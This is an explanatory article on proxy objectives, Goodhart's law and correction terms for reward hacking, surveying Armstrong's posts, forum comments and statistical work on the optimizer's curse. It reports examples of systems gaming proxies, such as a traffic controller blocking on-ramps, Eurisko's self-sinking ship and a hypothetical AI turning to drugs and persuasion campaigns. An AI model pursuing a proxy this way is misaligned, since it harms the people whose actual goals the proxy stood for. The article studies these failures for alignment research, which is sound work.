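# Correcting for the gap between an AI's proxy objective and the intended goal

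## What is a proxy objective, and what would a correction term correct?

A proxy objective is a goal that designers give an AI system in place of the goal they actually have. Designers use proxies because most human purposes are too complicated to write down exactly. Large internet platforms, for example, have mostly tuned their recommendation systems for clicks and viewing time, which looked like a reasonable sign that people valued what they saw. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) recounts critics' claims that the pursuit of clicks promoted misinformation, polarisation and anger.

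A system that compares many options and picks the one that scores highest on the proxy will sometimes pick one that scores well for reasons nobody intended. Researchers call this reward hacking. One proposed remedy is a correction term, a quantity added to the proxy to make up for the expected difference between what the proxy rewards and what the designers want.

### Objectives, gaps and corrections

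An objective is a function that scores each outcome, with higher scores for better outcomes. Decision theorists call it a utility function. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from numerical scores, it is called a reward function. A policy is a rule for how a system acts in each situation. The expected value of a policy is the average score of the outcomes it might produce, weighted by their probabilities. A maximiser is a system that adopts the policy with the highest expected value. A reward model is an objective that a neural network learns to compute, usually from people's judgements about which of two answers is better.

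The intended goal, U, is what the designers want. The proxy objective, V, is what they give the system. The gap between them, W = U − V, varies from outcome to outcome. The correction term, W′, is an estimate of W, and a system with a corrected objective maximises V + W′ instead of V.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, illustrated the gap in October 2019 with a nail factory. U is the number of true nails the factory produces, and V is the number of straight pieces of metal. Suppose the factory makes 1,000 straight pieces in a day and 990 of them are usable nails. The gap, W = U − V, is then −10, and V is a good guide to the factory's nail output. But a powerful system that maximises V has no reason to keep making nails, since plain rods count just as well. As it gains control of more of the world's metal production, V rises while U falls toward zero. If it makes a million rods and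 no nails, W is −1,000,000.

The gap W causes harm only when it varies across outcomes. If U were exactly 10 lower than V in every possible outcome, the policy that maximised V would also maximise U, and no correction would be needed. A W′ that equalled W everywhere would make V + W′ equal to U, so a perfect correction requires as much knowledge as a perfect objective. In practice, the hope is that an imperfect W′ can still be accurate enough to steer the system away from the outcomes where V is most misleading.

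The scale of V also matters once W′ is added. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number leaves its ranking of policies unchanged, so a maximiser of V alone behaves the same whether V counts pieces of metal singly or in thousands. But rescaling V without rescaling W′ can change which policy maximises V + W′. If V counts pieces in thousands while W′ counts single nails, the correction outweighs the proxy. Whoever supplies W′ therefore also has to decide how to weight W′ relative to V.

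### The weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Machine learning researchers often explain reward hacking as a case of this law, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) still frames the problem that way.

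Armstrong separated two claims that go under the name. The weak form holds only that a gap exists, because V is not U. The strong form holds that maximising V leaves U worse off than some default policy would, such as doing nothing or carrying on as before. Such a default is also called a reference policy. If π\_V is the policy that maximises V and π₀ is the default, the strong form says that

E[U | π\_V] < E[U | π₀],

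where E[U | π] is the expected value of U under the policy π.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) defined reward hacking by nearly the same inequality, but they also required the proxy V to correlate with U across the situations that the default policy encounters. Without that condition, a system told to maximise −U would count as a reward hacker, even though nobody would have picked −U as a proxy.

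One test case is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars influence the flow of many human-driven ones. The intended goal is a short total commute, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, commutes get shorter as average speed rises. But the system that maximised average speed learned to block the highway on-ramps, so highway traffic ran freely while the cars on the ramps stood still. Its median score on the intended goal was about −57,400, where less negative is better. A default policy modelled on human driving scored about −2,300, and a system trained directly on the intended goal scored about −900.

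Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives a small example in which the weak form holds without the strong one. Let U be the sum of happiness, x, and beauty, y, and let V count happiness alone. Resources are limited so that 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20, and neither x nor y can be negative. U is highest, at about 6.64, when x and y are both about 3.32. A maximiser of V puts everything into happiness, which leaves x at about 4.25, y at zero and U at about 4.25.

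Whether this counts as harm depends on the starting point. If x and y were both 3, U has dropped from 6 to 4.25. If they were both 2, U has risen slightly, from 4 to 4.25, but is still far below what was possible. Neth calls the shortfall from the best feasible outcome "ideal proxy loss" and the shortfall from the status quo "actual proxy loss". The strong form is a claim about actual proxy loss.

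So the strong form is not a logical truth, but Neth gives a condition under which it holds in the long run. In the model, a maximiser eventually drives every feature that V omits to its lowest possible value, because the resources that sustain those features could raise V instead. Maximising V must therefore eventually make the world worse than it was at the start if at least one omitted feature is so important that no other improvement could make up for losing it. Many human goals seem to have such a feature. For example, a department that maximised its publication count until no paper had any significance would be worse off than before, however many papers it published.

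Other papers use the same labels differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation of the proxy is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) does the same. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) reserve "strong" for cases where the goal falls to its minimum, and add a "benign" case where V stops being informative about U but U still reaches its maximum. These definitions describe what happens as selection on the proxy becomes ever stricter, and don't involve a default policy.

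### Four ways a gap can open

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the failures by mechanism. Regressional Goodhart occurs because a high proxy score partly reflects noise, meaning factors unrelated to the goal, so the tallest recruit is rarely the best basketball player. Extremal Goodhart occurs when extreme proxy values lie outside the conditions in which the proxy tracked the goal. For example, the tallest man on record, at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk. Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention raises the proxy without helping the goal, as when a teacher alters pupils' test scores. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when other agents exploit the proxy for their own ends. In a possibly apocryphal story from colonial India, the British offered a bounty for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

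The mechanisms often occur together, but correcting for them requires very different information. Any inexact proxy has regressional error, which produces the optimizer's curse, where the option with the highest estimate tends to be overestimated. Someone who knows how noisy the proxy is can at least calculate how much to discount a high score. Past errors are much less useful for predicting extremal error, because the system has moved into conditions that nobody has observed. For causal and adversarial error, W depends on what the system does to the world and how others respond, which a table of past errors doesn't show.

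### A goal that is hard to measure and a goal that is hard to define

Employers run into Goodhart's law too, but Armstrong (2019), in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, argued that their situation differs from that of an AI system with a badly chosen target. An employer and an employee both know roughly what the intended goal U is, for instance a successful company. Success is hard to measure, so the employer pays by share price, which also serves as a check on the employee's private aims.

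With an AI system, the difficulty is that U is hard to define. V is the system's aim, not a check on some other aim, so the designers can write both their best guess at U and their uncertainty about that guess into the objective. This option wouldn't help an employer, because replacing the share price with a long statement of everything uncertain about the word "success" would only give a better-informed employee more room for self-serving readings. The argument assumes that the AI system actually pursues the objective its designers write.

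Armstrong illustrated the idea with a robot that crosses a grid to reach a flag and loses one point for every turn it takes. With no other instruction, the robot runs over a baby in its path. If the designer adds a penalty of 100 points for the baby, the robot spares the baby and crushes some vases. If the designer also adds a penalty for vases, the robot would still have no reason to avoid anything else the designer forgot to penalize.

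The alternative is to treat the baby as one example of the things that people value. From a set of hand-labelled objects, the system estimates that people care about roughly one unfamiliar object in six, and value each of those a tenth as much as the baby. Each unknown object in the robot's path then carries a one-in-six chance of a 10-point loss, which is an expected penalty of roughly 1.7 points. The best route now takes nine turns and crosses two unknown objects, for an expected score of −9 − 10 × 2/6, or about −12.3. The penalty is a simple correction term that protects things the designer never listed, though its accuracy depends on the one-in-six estimate.

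It was much less clear where such an estimate would come from outside a toy grid. Wei Dai, a commenter on the post, asked in what form designers would encode their uncertainty and how the system could discover a harm they had wrongly treated as impossible. Armstrong answered that this part of the proposal was aspirational and underdeveloped.

### Who computes the correction?

In the October 2019 post that introduced the nail factory, Armstrong proposed to obtain W′ from the strong form of Goodhart's law alone, by averaging over the possible gaps consistent with it. Isnasene, a pseudonymous user of the AI Alignment Forum, accepted in a reply that a system aware of the gap should not simply maximise V, but asked how anyone would build such a system (*All of Isnasene's Comments + Replies*).

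A system that knows only the proxy V cannot estimate the probability of different gaps, because W is U − V and any estimate of W requires some knowledge of U that V does not contain. The designers used V because they could not write U down. Isnasene considered having the system construct a simpler proxy for V, maximise that, and observe how far the result strays from V. But using that error to estimate the gap between V and U requires assuming that the two gaps behave alike, and nothing in V supports that assumption.

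The designer could instead program the system to maximise V + W′ from the start. The system would then not need to understand that V is a stand-in, but the designer would have to compute W′, and its right value depends on how capable the system is. If the system can modify itself, its capability will change, so the designer needs W′ as a function of capability, including at levels that no existing system has reached. Isnasene called this rather risky.

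A later example in the same discussion shows this dependence. U is x + 2y, V is x, and x and y draw on a shared pool, so their sum cannot exceed 20. At the start, x is 2, y is 10 and U is 22. A system that raises x to 10 leaves y unchanged, so U rises to 30 and the gap, which equals 2y, stays at 20. A more capable system can raise x to 20, but each unit beyond 10 reduces y by one. The gap shrinks to zero, and U ends at 20, below its starting value. A designer who had studied only the weaker system would have measured a constant gap and concluded, correctly for that system, that V needed no correction. Knowing that V omits exactly one factor would not have helped much either, because the point at which to stop raising x depends on the size of the pool and how much y is worth.

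The designer could also leave the calculation of W′ to the AI. As Isnasene pointed out, the AI would still know only the proxy, and the problem would be worse because the designer would now be relying on its answer. Armstrong's brief reply addressed a premise of the comment and left both questions open. He wrote that maximising a proxy does harm for the kinds of things humans typically care about, not for utility functions in general, and that this fact about human goals is the extra information available.

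## Why is it not enough to tell the AI that its objective is imperfect?

At a minimum, a designer could tell a system that the gap exists. Armstrong's *All I know is Goodhart* (2019), the post that introduced the nail factory, works out what a system would do with only that information. Knowing the weak form of Goodhart's law, that the proxy V differs from the intended goal U, does not change the system's behaviour. Knowing the strong form, that maximising V leaves U lower than the default would, does produce a correction term. But this assumption concerns a single policy, and commenters on the post soon pointed out that it rules out very little.

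### Errors that cancel

A system that doesn't know W can still list the gaps it considers possible and give each one a probability. Each candidate W is a complete function, with a value for every outcome. Suppose the system has no idea in which direction V errs, so that for every candidate W the opposite function, −W, is equally likely. The two cancel, and for every policy π

E[U | π] = E[V | π] + E[W | π] = E[V | π],

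where the average runs over the candidate gaps as well as the outcomes. The policy with the highest expected U is therefore the one with the highest expected V. The system maximises V exactly as it would if it believed V were perfect, whether the possible errors are tiny or enormous.

The nail factory shows why this symmetry is a strange assumption. If the gap is W, the intended goal is V + W, the number of nails. If the gap is −W, the intended goal is V − W. This equals 2V − U, or twice the number of metal pieces minus the number of nails, so a million rods and no nails would score 2,000,000. A system with symmetric uncertainty assigns equal probability to the factory's owners wanting this and wanting nails. People who worry about Goodhart's law already know that their goals aren't like this, and Armstrong's next step was to give the system that knowledge.

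### What the strong form adds

Suppose the system also knows that π\_V, the policy that maximises V, does no better on U than the default π₀:

E[U | π₀] ≥ E[U | π\_V].

The system can test each candidate gap against this condition. For a particular W, it replaces U with V + W on both sides:

E[V | π₀] + E[W | π₀] ≥ E[V | π\_V] + E[W | π\_V].

Moving the V terms to the right gives

E[W | π₀] − E[W | π\_V] ≥ C, where C = E[V | π\_V] − E[V | π₀].

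C is how much more V the system gets by maximising V than by following the default. It can't be negative, because no policy scores higher on V than π\_V, and it grows as the system becomes more capable. So the gap must be worse under π\_V than under the default by at least C.

In the nail factory, suppose the default is an ordinary day's output of 1,000 pieces and π\_V produces the million rods. Then C is 999,000. The gap falls from −10 to −1,000,000, a difference of 999,990, so this W passes. The opposite gap gives a difference of −999,990 and fails.

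Whenever C is positive, a gap and its opposite can't both pass, so the system discards at least half of the probability it had assigned to the candidates, and the remaining gaps no longer cancel out. The system then maximises V + W′, where W′ is the probability-weighted average of the surviving gaps. Since every surviving gap makes the default at least as good as π\_V, their average does too, so the corrected system never ranks π\_V above the default.

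Suppose, for example, that a system can choose among three policies. The gaps between the proxy and the intended goal at the moderate and extreme policies are independent, and each is equally likely to be positive or negative.

| Policy | V | Possible gap | Expected U, weak form only | Expected U, strong form added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 5 | +2 or −2 | 5 | 5 |
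| Extreme | 10 | +12 or −12 | 10 | −2 |

Given only the weak form, the system picks the extreme policy. The strong form requires the gap at the extreme policy to be at least 10 lower than the gap at the default, which rules out +12 and leaves only −12. The extreme policy's value drops to −2, so the system picks the moderate policy, where U will be either 3 or 7. Adding this one fact about the goal replaces a reckless choice with a good one, and nobody has to describe U.

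### A policy that the assumption leaves alone

Suppose we add a near-extreme policy with a V of 9.9 and its own gap of +12 or −12, independent of the others. The extreme policy still has the highest V, so the assumption still applies only to that policy. The near-extreme policy's two possible gaps remain equally likely and cancel out, so its expected U is 9.9 and the system picks it. Half the time its U will be 21.9, and the other half it will be −2.1, slightly worse than the extreme policy that the system had learned to avoid.

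A commenter on *All I know is Goodhart* raised this objection in general terms. The strong form restricts the gap under the default policy and under π\_V. What we can infer from this about the gap under a different policy depends on how the three gaps are related, and they are hardly related if the gap could be any function. The system will find another policy that has a very high V and fails in its own way.

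The prior in the example makes the near-extreme policy a good bet, but nobody would believe that prior. Two policies that score 10 and 9.9 on the same proxy probably do so by similar means, so if one has stopped making nails, the other probably has too. Let q be the probability that the near-extreme policy shares the extreme policy's gap of −12. Its expected U is then 21.9 − 24q, which is below the moderate policy's 5 only when q is more than about 0.70. The right choice therefore depends on the value of q, which can't be derived from Goodhart's law.

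As a possible repair, the commenter suggested assuming that the default beats every policy that does "too well" on V. If "too well" means above 9, the system rejects both high-scoring policies and picks the moderate one. If it means above 9.95, the system accepts the near-extreme policy again. Someone has to choose the threshold, and the commenter suspected that the result might just be a complicated way to specify a satisficer, a system that stops at a good enough score. The reply in the thread was "You can't get too much work from a single bit of information". Armstrong had also written in the post that the effect wasn't enough to converge on a good U.

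Another commenter doubted that anyone could treat W as a difference between two known quantities. Suppose U is one person's sense of beauty. Researchers can ask the person to rate some paintings and compare the ratings with a learned "beauty function", but the sample is finite, and a rating is only a measurement of the sense of beauty. q is hard to learn from such data, partly because the extreme policies lead to outcomes that nobody has rated. Armstrong replied that knowing a measure fails under extreme conditions is still much better than knowing nothing. That's true in the three-policy example, but adding one more policy can undo the benefit.

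### Why the form of the goal does not reveal when to stop

Even knowing a lot about the structure of U may not be enough, as Isnasene's example was meant to show. In the example, U is x + 2y, V is x, and the two factors share a pool of 20. The designer understandably chose V because y had stayed at 10 in all past experience while x varied between 1 and 4, so nobody had seen what happened when y changed.

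Suppose the designer now learns that U is x plus some multiple of one other factor, and that the two factors share a limited pool. The designer still doesn't know which factor is missing, how much it is worth or how large the pool is. The following cases all fit the same past experience.

| Value of one unit of y | Size of the pool | U at the start | Best place to stop | U there | U when V is highest |
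|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 22 | x = 10 | 30 | 20 |
| 2 | 14 | 22 | x = 4 | 24 | 14 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 22 | x = 990 | 1,010 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 7 | x = 20 | 20 | 20 |

If the pool is 14, the system should stop at the highest x that anyone has already seen, but if the pool is 1,000, it can continue almost indefinitely, and maximising V outright would lose only 10 of a possible 1,010. If y is worth less than x, the system should never stop, because trading y for x is an improvement.

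The strong form of Goodhart's law does help here, because it rules out the last two cases, in which maximising V leaves U higher than it was at the start. If one unit of y is worth a and the pool has size R, then U starts at 2 + 10a and maximising V ends with U = R. The strong form therefore requires R to be at most 2 + 10a. Since x has reached 4 while y was 10, R must be at least 14, so a must be at least 1.2. The system can infer that a unit of the missing factor is worth more than a unit of x, and that it should stop once the pool runs out.

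But it can't infer when that will be. Even if the designer also knew that a is 2, the pool could be anywhere from 14 to 22, and the best stopping point anywhere from x = 4 to x = 12. A system that continued to 12 with a pool of 14 would leave y at 2 and U at 16, below the starting value of 22. One that stopped at 4 with a pool of 22 would reach a U of 24 when 32 was possible. If a is unknown, the strong form sets no upper limit on the stopping point.

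It also matters which factor the proxy leaves out. In Neth's example, U is x + 2y and the two factors share a pool of 5, but V is y. Maximising V puts everything into the more valuable factor, which also maximises U. No correction is needed, even though the goal and the constraint have the same form as in Isnasene's example.

People pursuing their own goals can often stop in time because they notice they are becoming less happy. Isnasene pointed out that this requires access to U, or at least to a better proxy than V, which a system with only V lacks. Neth considers a similar approach for designers, who would let a system maximise V until things get worse, then switch it off and build a better proxy. They would need to know only whether U is rising or falling, not its value. Even that can be hard to tell, since the damage may come late and U may fall for unrelated reasons, such as a natural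 disaster. The method also relies on people continuing to watch the system, rather than on a correction built into it.

### What the fear of Goodhart's law reveals

Armstrong's reply to Isnasene treated the strong form as information about human goals. Armstrong's *The reverse Goodhart problem* develops the point with the mirror-image goal, 2V − U. The same proxy tracks both the original goal and its mirror image under ordinary conditions, and anyone who could define U and V could also define the mirror image. Yet people expect the proxy to fail in the harmful direction, so they must know something particular about their goals.

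Some less artificial goals have proxies that err in the helpful direction. Someone who wants high average welfare might use the welfare of the worst-off person as a proxy. If the worst-off person's welfare keeps rising, average welfare must eventually rise too, because the average is never lower than the minimum.

Several commenters thought the mirror image was a trick, because it contains V by construction and so V is bound to track it. They thought a designer who had really started from that goal would almost certainly have ended up with a different proxy. One of them explained the harmful direction more generally. V and U are correlated under familiar conditions, but strong optimisation leads far from those conditions, and U falls back toward its average unless there is a separate reason for the correlation to continue. Isnasene had similarly argued that this fall does harm when the world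 already scores unusually high on U, as it does for people who have spent a long time improving the world.

This explanation seems better than an appeal to human values alone, because it also covers the department that counts publications and the factory that counts metal. But it doesn't make the correction easier to compute. Isnasene accepted that a system might know it should stop at some point, and then asked "what metric do you actually use in making the decision to stop?"

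Armstrong's most detailed answer, *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019), came two months after the original post. It argued that single-mindedly pursuing a proxy is sometimes correct, and that the cases where it isn't show what the designers have left out. In its example, a robot can move one square per turn along a row of three. One candidate goal gives a point for each turn in the left square, and the other for each turn in the right square. The robot believes the first goal is correct with probability 50.1% and the second with 49.9%, and it can't learn more. The best policy is to go left and stay there forever.

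A robot that commits to the likelier goal ignores the other one, even if their probabilities differ by only 0.2 percentage points. People on both sides would agree to this policy before learning which goal the robot will find likelier, though it seems wrong to ignore a goal over so small a difference, and the losing side would object once it learned the probabilities. If each goal is equally likely to come out ahead, someone who wants the robot in the right-hand square has an even chance of getting a point every turn, or half a point per turn on average. A robot that moves back and forth without pausing would give them only a quarter of a point per turn, because it spends half its time in the middle square.

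Rohin Shah noted in the Alignment Newsletter that this conclusion depends on the robot being unable to learn. If it could gather information about the true goal, committing to the more likely candidate would almost always be worse. Armstrong agreed.

The example also shows that uncertainty between goals doesn't by itself make a system compromise. Demski's *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019) makes the same point with a system that assigns equal probability to its goal being to make paperclips and its goal being to make staples. The system has no reason to make half of each. It might make an object that serves as both, but if such objects take more material, it will do better to gamble on one goal and ignore the other.

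Whether the robot compromises between the two goals depends on which options exist. In a variation on the robot's world, Armstrong added a square worth 0.7 points under the first goal and 0.5 under the second. The robot expects about 0.60 points per turn there, compared with 0.501 in the left square, so it moves to the compromise. In another variation, the new square is worth 1.5 points under the first goal and −0.1 under the second. The robot expects about 0.70 points per turn there, so it moves to that square even though this harms the second goal, which it considers almost as likely as the first.

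This behaviour can be optimal, and Armstrong listed conditions under which people shouldn't fear it. The system must average over all the candidate goals instead of maximising the likeliest one. The true goal must be among the candidates, and the system must not penalise it for being complicated. The goals must be on comparable scales. Otherwise, a goal with a probability of 1% and scores a hundred times larger counts as much as a near-certain one. The system must also account for any diminishing returns in a goal, where each further unit adds less value.

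In *If I were a well-intentioned AI... II*, Armstrong (2020) imagined a system that wants to do what people want but knows little about what that is. If its designers tell it that they fear Goodhart's law, it can infer that at least one of the conditions probably fails. Perhaps the true goal has diminishing returns, or the learning process has given it too low a probability, or the scales are wrong. This gives the system information about U that it would not have if it knew only V.

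Different flaws in an objective call for different corrections. Suppose the designers tell the two-square robot that they would be unhappy if it stayed on the left forever. If the goals have diminishing returns, the robot should keep visiting both squares. If the learning process marked down the second goal for being complicated, the robot should perhaps go right and stay there. The same warning supports either policy, so the robot needs to know why the designers are worried before it can choose.

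This kind of correction cannot protect something that is missing from all the candidate goals. Armstrong accepted this limit in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021). If a system's candidate goals are all functions of world GDP and human survival, every average of them is too, so no average will make the system value people's happiness. Even if a designer warned the system that all these goals are imperfect, it would still have no variable to represent the missing happiness. Armstrong was therefore looking for ways that a system could add new variables as its power and knowledge grew.

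## Can a designer write the correction by hand?

A correction is easiest to write when V is a noisy measurement of U and the designer knows how noisy it is. An exact statistical formula then gives a W′ for every option. But the designer has to supply a few numbers for the formula, and a moderate mistake in one of them can make the system choose the wrong option.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose an analyst estimates the value of several investments, and each estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average. An executive who always picks the investment with the highest estimate will still tend to be disappointed, because an investment is more likely to have the highest estimate if the analyst overestimated it. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and proposed a remedy.

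*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their simplest example. Three options each have a true value of zero, and the errors in their estimates are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation, or typical size, of 1. Each estimate is zero on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. An executive who takes the highest estimate at face value therefore expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. The average disappointment grows as the executive compares more options.

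The average disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ. If those values are −1, 0 and 1, the executive picks the best option 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54. The 2006 paper gave only 0.22 because of a mistake in its simulation, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected. Errors that the estimates share also do less harm. If an analyst overestimates the oil in a field, every plan for developing the field looks too good, but their ranking may hardly change.

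The proof is short. Let a be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best. The disappointment is Vₐ − Uₐ. Since U\_b is at least as large as Uₐ, and Vₐ is at least as large as V\_b,

Vₐ − Uₐ ≥ Vₐ − U\_b ≥ V\_b − U\_b.

The last term, the error in the estimate of b, averages zero because the estimates are unbiased. The average disappointment therefore can't be negative, and it is positive whenever the executive might pick the wrong option.

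Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the executive believed about the options before the analysis. If the true values and the errors both follow bell curves, the best corrected estimate is

E[U | V] = m + k(V − m), where k = var(U) / (var(U) + var(error)).

Here m is the average true value under the prior, and var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The factor k is close to 1 when the estimate is reliable, so the correction changes little, and close to 0 when the estimate is noisy, so the corrected value stays near m. Statisticians call this adjustment toward the average shrinkage. The correction term is W′ = −(1 − k)(V − m), a deduction that increases as a score rises above the average.

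*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) explains why an executive who chooses by corrected values will not be disappointed on average. The corrected value of an option is, by definition, its average true value given all the estimates. This holds for every option, including the one the executive picks, so picking introduces no bias. The choices are also at least as good on average as those based on the raw estimates.

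Often, though, the correction doesn't change the choice. If all the estimates are equally noisy and share a prior, k is the same for each, and the option with the highest raw score still has the highest corrected score. The executive just expects less from it. The correction changes the decision when some estimates are noisier than others.

A commenter on Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gave an example with ten boxes of gold coins. The label on one box is exact and reads 50. The labels on the other nine are each off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest of them reads 60. All nine of those boxes hold 45 coins, and the 60 is just the label with the largest upward error, so the box marked 50 is the right choice.

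### How a small mistake changes the choice

Suppose a system must choose between two options. Under the prior, the true values of such options average 5, with a standard deviation of 2. Option A scores 10 on the proxy, with a typical error of 1. Option B scores 14, with a typical error of 3.

For A, k is 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8, and the corrected value is 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 9. For B, k is 4 / (4 + 9), or about 0.31, and the corrected value is about 7.8. The correction takes 1 point from A and about 6.2 from B, so the system rightly picks A.

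If the designer believes that B's error is also 1, the corrected value of B is 12.2, so the system picks B. It then gets 7.8 on average, when it could have had 9. A smaller mistake would also reverse the choice, since any estimate of B's error below about 2.2 is enough. Some mistakes about the prior would reverse it too.

| What the designer assumes | Corrected value of A | Corrected value of B | Choice |
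|---|---|---|---|
| The correct figures | 9.0 | 7.8 | A |
| B's error is 1, not 3 | 9.0 | 12.2 | B |
| True values have a standard deviation of 4, not 2 | 9.7 | 10.8 | B |
| True values average 8, not 5 | 9.6 | 9.8 | B |

The shape of the errors matters as well as their size. *Robust Delegation*, an essay by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI alignment, gives an example in which an option's true value follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its proxy score is always exactly 10 too high or 10 too low. The essay points out that a Bayesian estimate can remove almost all of this noise. If an option scores 10.5, its true value is either 0.5 or 20.5, and 20.5 is practically impossible. If another scores −7.5, its true value is almost certainly 2.5, so the second option is better.

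But a designer who knew only the variance of the errors and assumed that they followed a bell curve would use the shrinkage formula. With k at about 0.01, the corrected scores would be roughly 0.1 and −0.07, so the system would pick the worse option even though the designer had the right prior and variance.

People who use shrinkage have reason to worry about such mistakes. Online platforms such as Meta, where Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues work, run large numbers of experiments and keep the changes that seem to succeed. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025), they warn that Bayesian corrections are sensitive to the choice of prior, arguably even more so when someone has selected the results. They propose an extra shrinkage factor for each experiment to reduce this sensitivity.

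The 2026 version of *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* tests the standard method in 10,000 simulated experiments. The simulation drew the true effects from exactly the distribution the correction assumed, then selected the results that passed a conventional significance test. The raw estimates of the selected effects were too high, while the corrected ones were right on average. This confirms the theory when the prior is correct, which a designer can guarantee only in a simulation.

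A company can at least fit its prior to the results of earlier experiments. It's much less clear what a designer could fit a prior to for an AI system that may do things nobody has tried. Ben-Haim raises this difficulty in notes that ask of the probability distributions in Smith and Winkler's method, "where do you get these pdf's?"

Designers can avoid the prior by choosing an option with one estimate and predicting its value with a second, independent one. The second estimate is unbiased because its errors did not influence the choice. But this corrects only the forecast, not the choice. It also requires a second, unbiased measurement of U, which would reduce the need for a proxy.

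### A correction for a thousand unknowns

Besides any noise in the gap, a designer may know that V omits things people care about, and roughly how many, without knowing which ones. Armstrong's *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018) shows how much a system can do with this knowledge.

In the model, 1,005 variables might matter to people. The system knows that people care about five of them and about 100 of the other 1,000, but it doesn't know which 100. It has a budget of 1,000 units. Each variable's value is the square root of the units spent on it, so returns diminish, and spending 200 units on a variable raises it to about 14.

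If the objective is the mean of the five known variables, the system allocates 200 units to each and leaves everything else at zero, which is the usual Goodhart failure. Armstrong instead proposes defining the objective as the mean of all 105 variables people care about. The system can't compute this mean, but it can compute its expected value because each of the 1,000 candidates has a one-in-ten chance of mattering.

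A third objective is the lowest value among the 105. It encodes the idea that human value is fragile, so that losing one important thing can spoil the rest. In the simplest case, where every variable costs the same to raise, the three objectives have these results:

| What the system maximises | Each known variable | Each candidate | Mean of the 105 that matter | Lowest of the 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
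| Mean of the known five | 14.1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Expected mean of the 105 | 8.2 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 0.82 |
| Expected minimum of the 105 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Both alternatives protect things that nobody has identified. The difference between them matters more when some variables are hard to improve. Armstrong made up to 99 of the candidates "stiff", meaning much harder to raise. A system that maximises the expected mean leaves these barely above zero, because the same resources raise other variables more. People probably care about some of the stiff variables, so this is a serious loss by the designer's own understanding of human values.

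A system that maximises the expected minimum also neglects the stiff variables when there are only a few, which works only if people care about none of them. That becomes less likely as the number of stiff variables grows. With 40, the chance is only about 1.4%, and the system raises all 1,005 variables together. Armstrong thought this cautious behaviour was much closer to what designers would want, and noted that it came from ordinary maximisation of an expected value.

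The caution wastes resources. When every variable takes the same resources to increase, the system that maximises the expected mean spends 600 of its 1,000 units on candidate variables that nobody cares about, and the one that maximises the expected minimum spends nearly 900. Wei Dai raised this concern about Armstrong's later proposals, asking why a permanently fuzzy objective wouldn't waste an astronomical amount of resources. Armstrong replied that people might choose to accept a known loss to avoid a likely disaster, especially if their values have diminishing returns.

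The model also makes the designer's task much easier by assuming that the list of 1,000 candidate variables is complete and that more of each variable is either good or irrelevant. Armstrong acknowledged that a real system might suspect that people care about a variable without knowing whether they want it high or low. When asked how the model deals with other agents who exploit the objective, he answered, "It doesn't, not really." Another commenter suspected that the real world has too many variables for anyone to carry out the calculation.

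### Treating a penalty as an example

Designers often learn about a gap one failure at a time. They see the system do something bad, add a penalty for it, and run the system again. Together, the penalties form a handwritten W′, which is negative for the penalised behaviours and zero for everything else.

*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes a likely problem with hand-written corrections. If a system's top-ranked plan triggers a penalty, its next choice may be the most similar plan that doesn't. In the article's example, programmers build an AI to make people happy, and it plans to give them heroin. They add a penalty of 100 points for giving people heroin, and it plans to give them cocaine instead. They penalise the drugs on the prohibited list, and it starts to plan research on a new one. After further penalties, it considers paying people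 to administer heroin, and then running an advertising campaign to persuade people to take it voluntarily.

Each new penalty seems to work until the system becomes capable enough to find the next option. This problem arises in domains with too many similar options for anyone to list, unlike a game such as noughts and crosses, where a designer can check every square and confirm that none is a substitute for the forbidden one.

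A commenter on Armstrong's *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* found a real case in Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat used to design fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required each fleet to hold some ships back as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships for this, so damaged ships at the front could swap places with fresh ones. The organisers changed the rule for the 1982 tournament, but by Lenat's account the changes created more loopholes than they closed. One new design included a ship that sank itself when damaged so it wouldn't slow the fleet.

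Armstrong proposed having the system treat each penalty as evidence of what the designers want. Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, and its designer forbids breaking white vases. It then breaks a blue one, and the designer forbids that too. A robot that follows these rules literally can still break vases of any other colour, but one that looks for what the rules have in common could infer that it shouldn't break vases at all.

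The robot in Armstrong's grid, which treats the baby as an example of what to avoid, applies the same idea more broadly. Armstrong compared this to image recognition. Modern networks learn a broad category, such as dogs, from examples, and a network that recognised only the exact photographs it was trained on would be useless. He hoped a system could learn what people value in a similar way, and could also learn to allow for people's overconfidence about their own lists.

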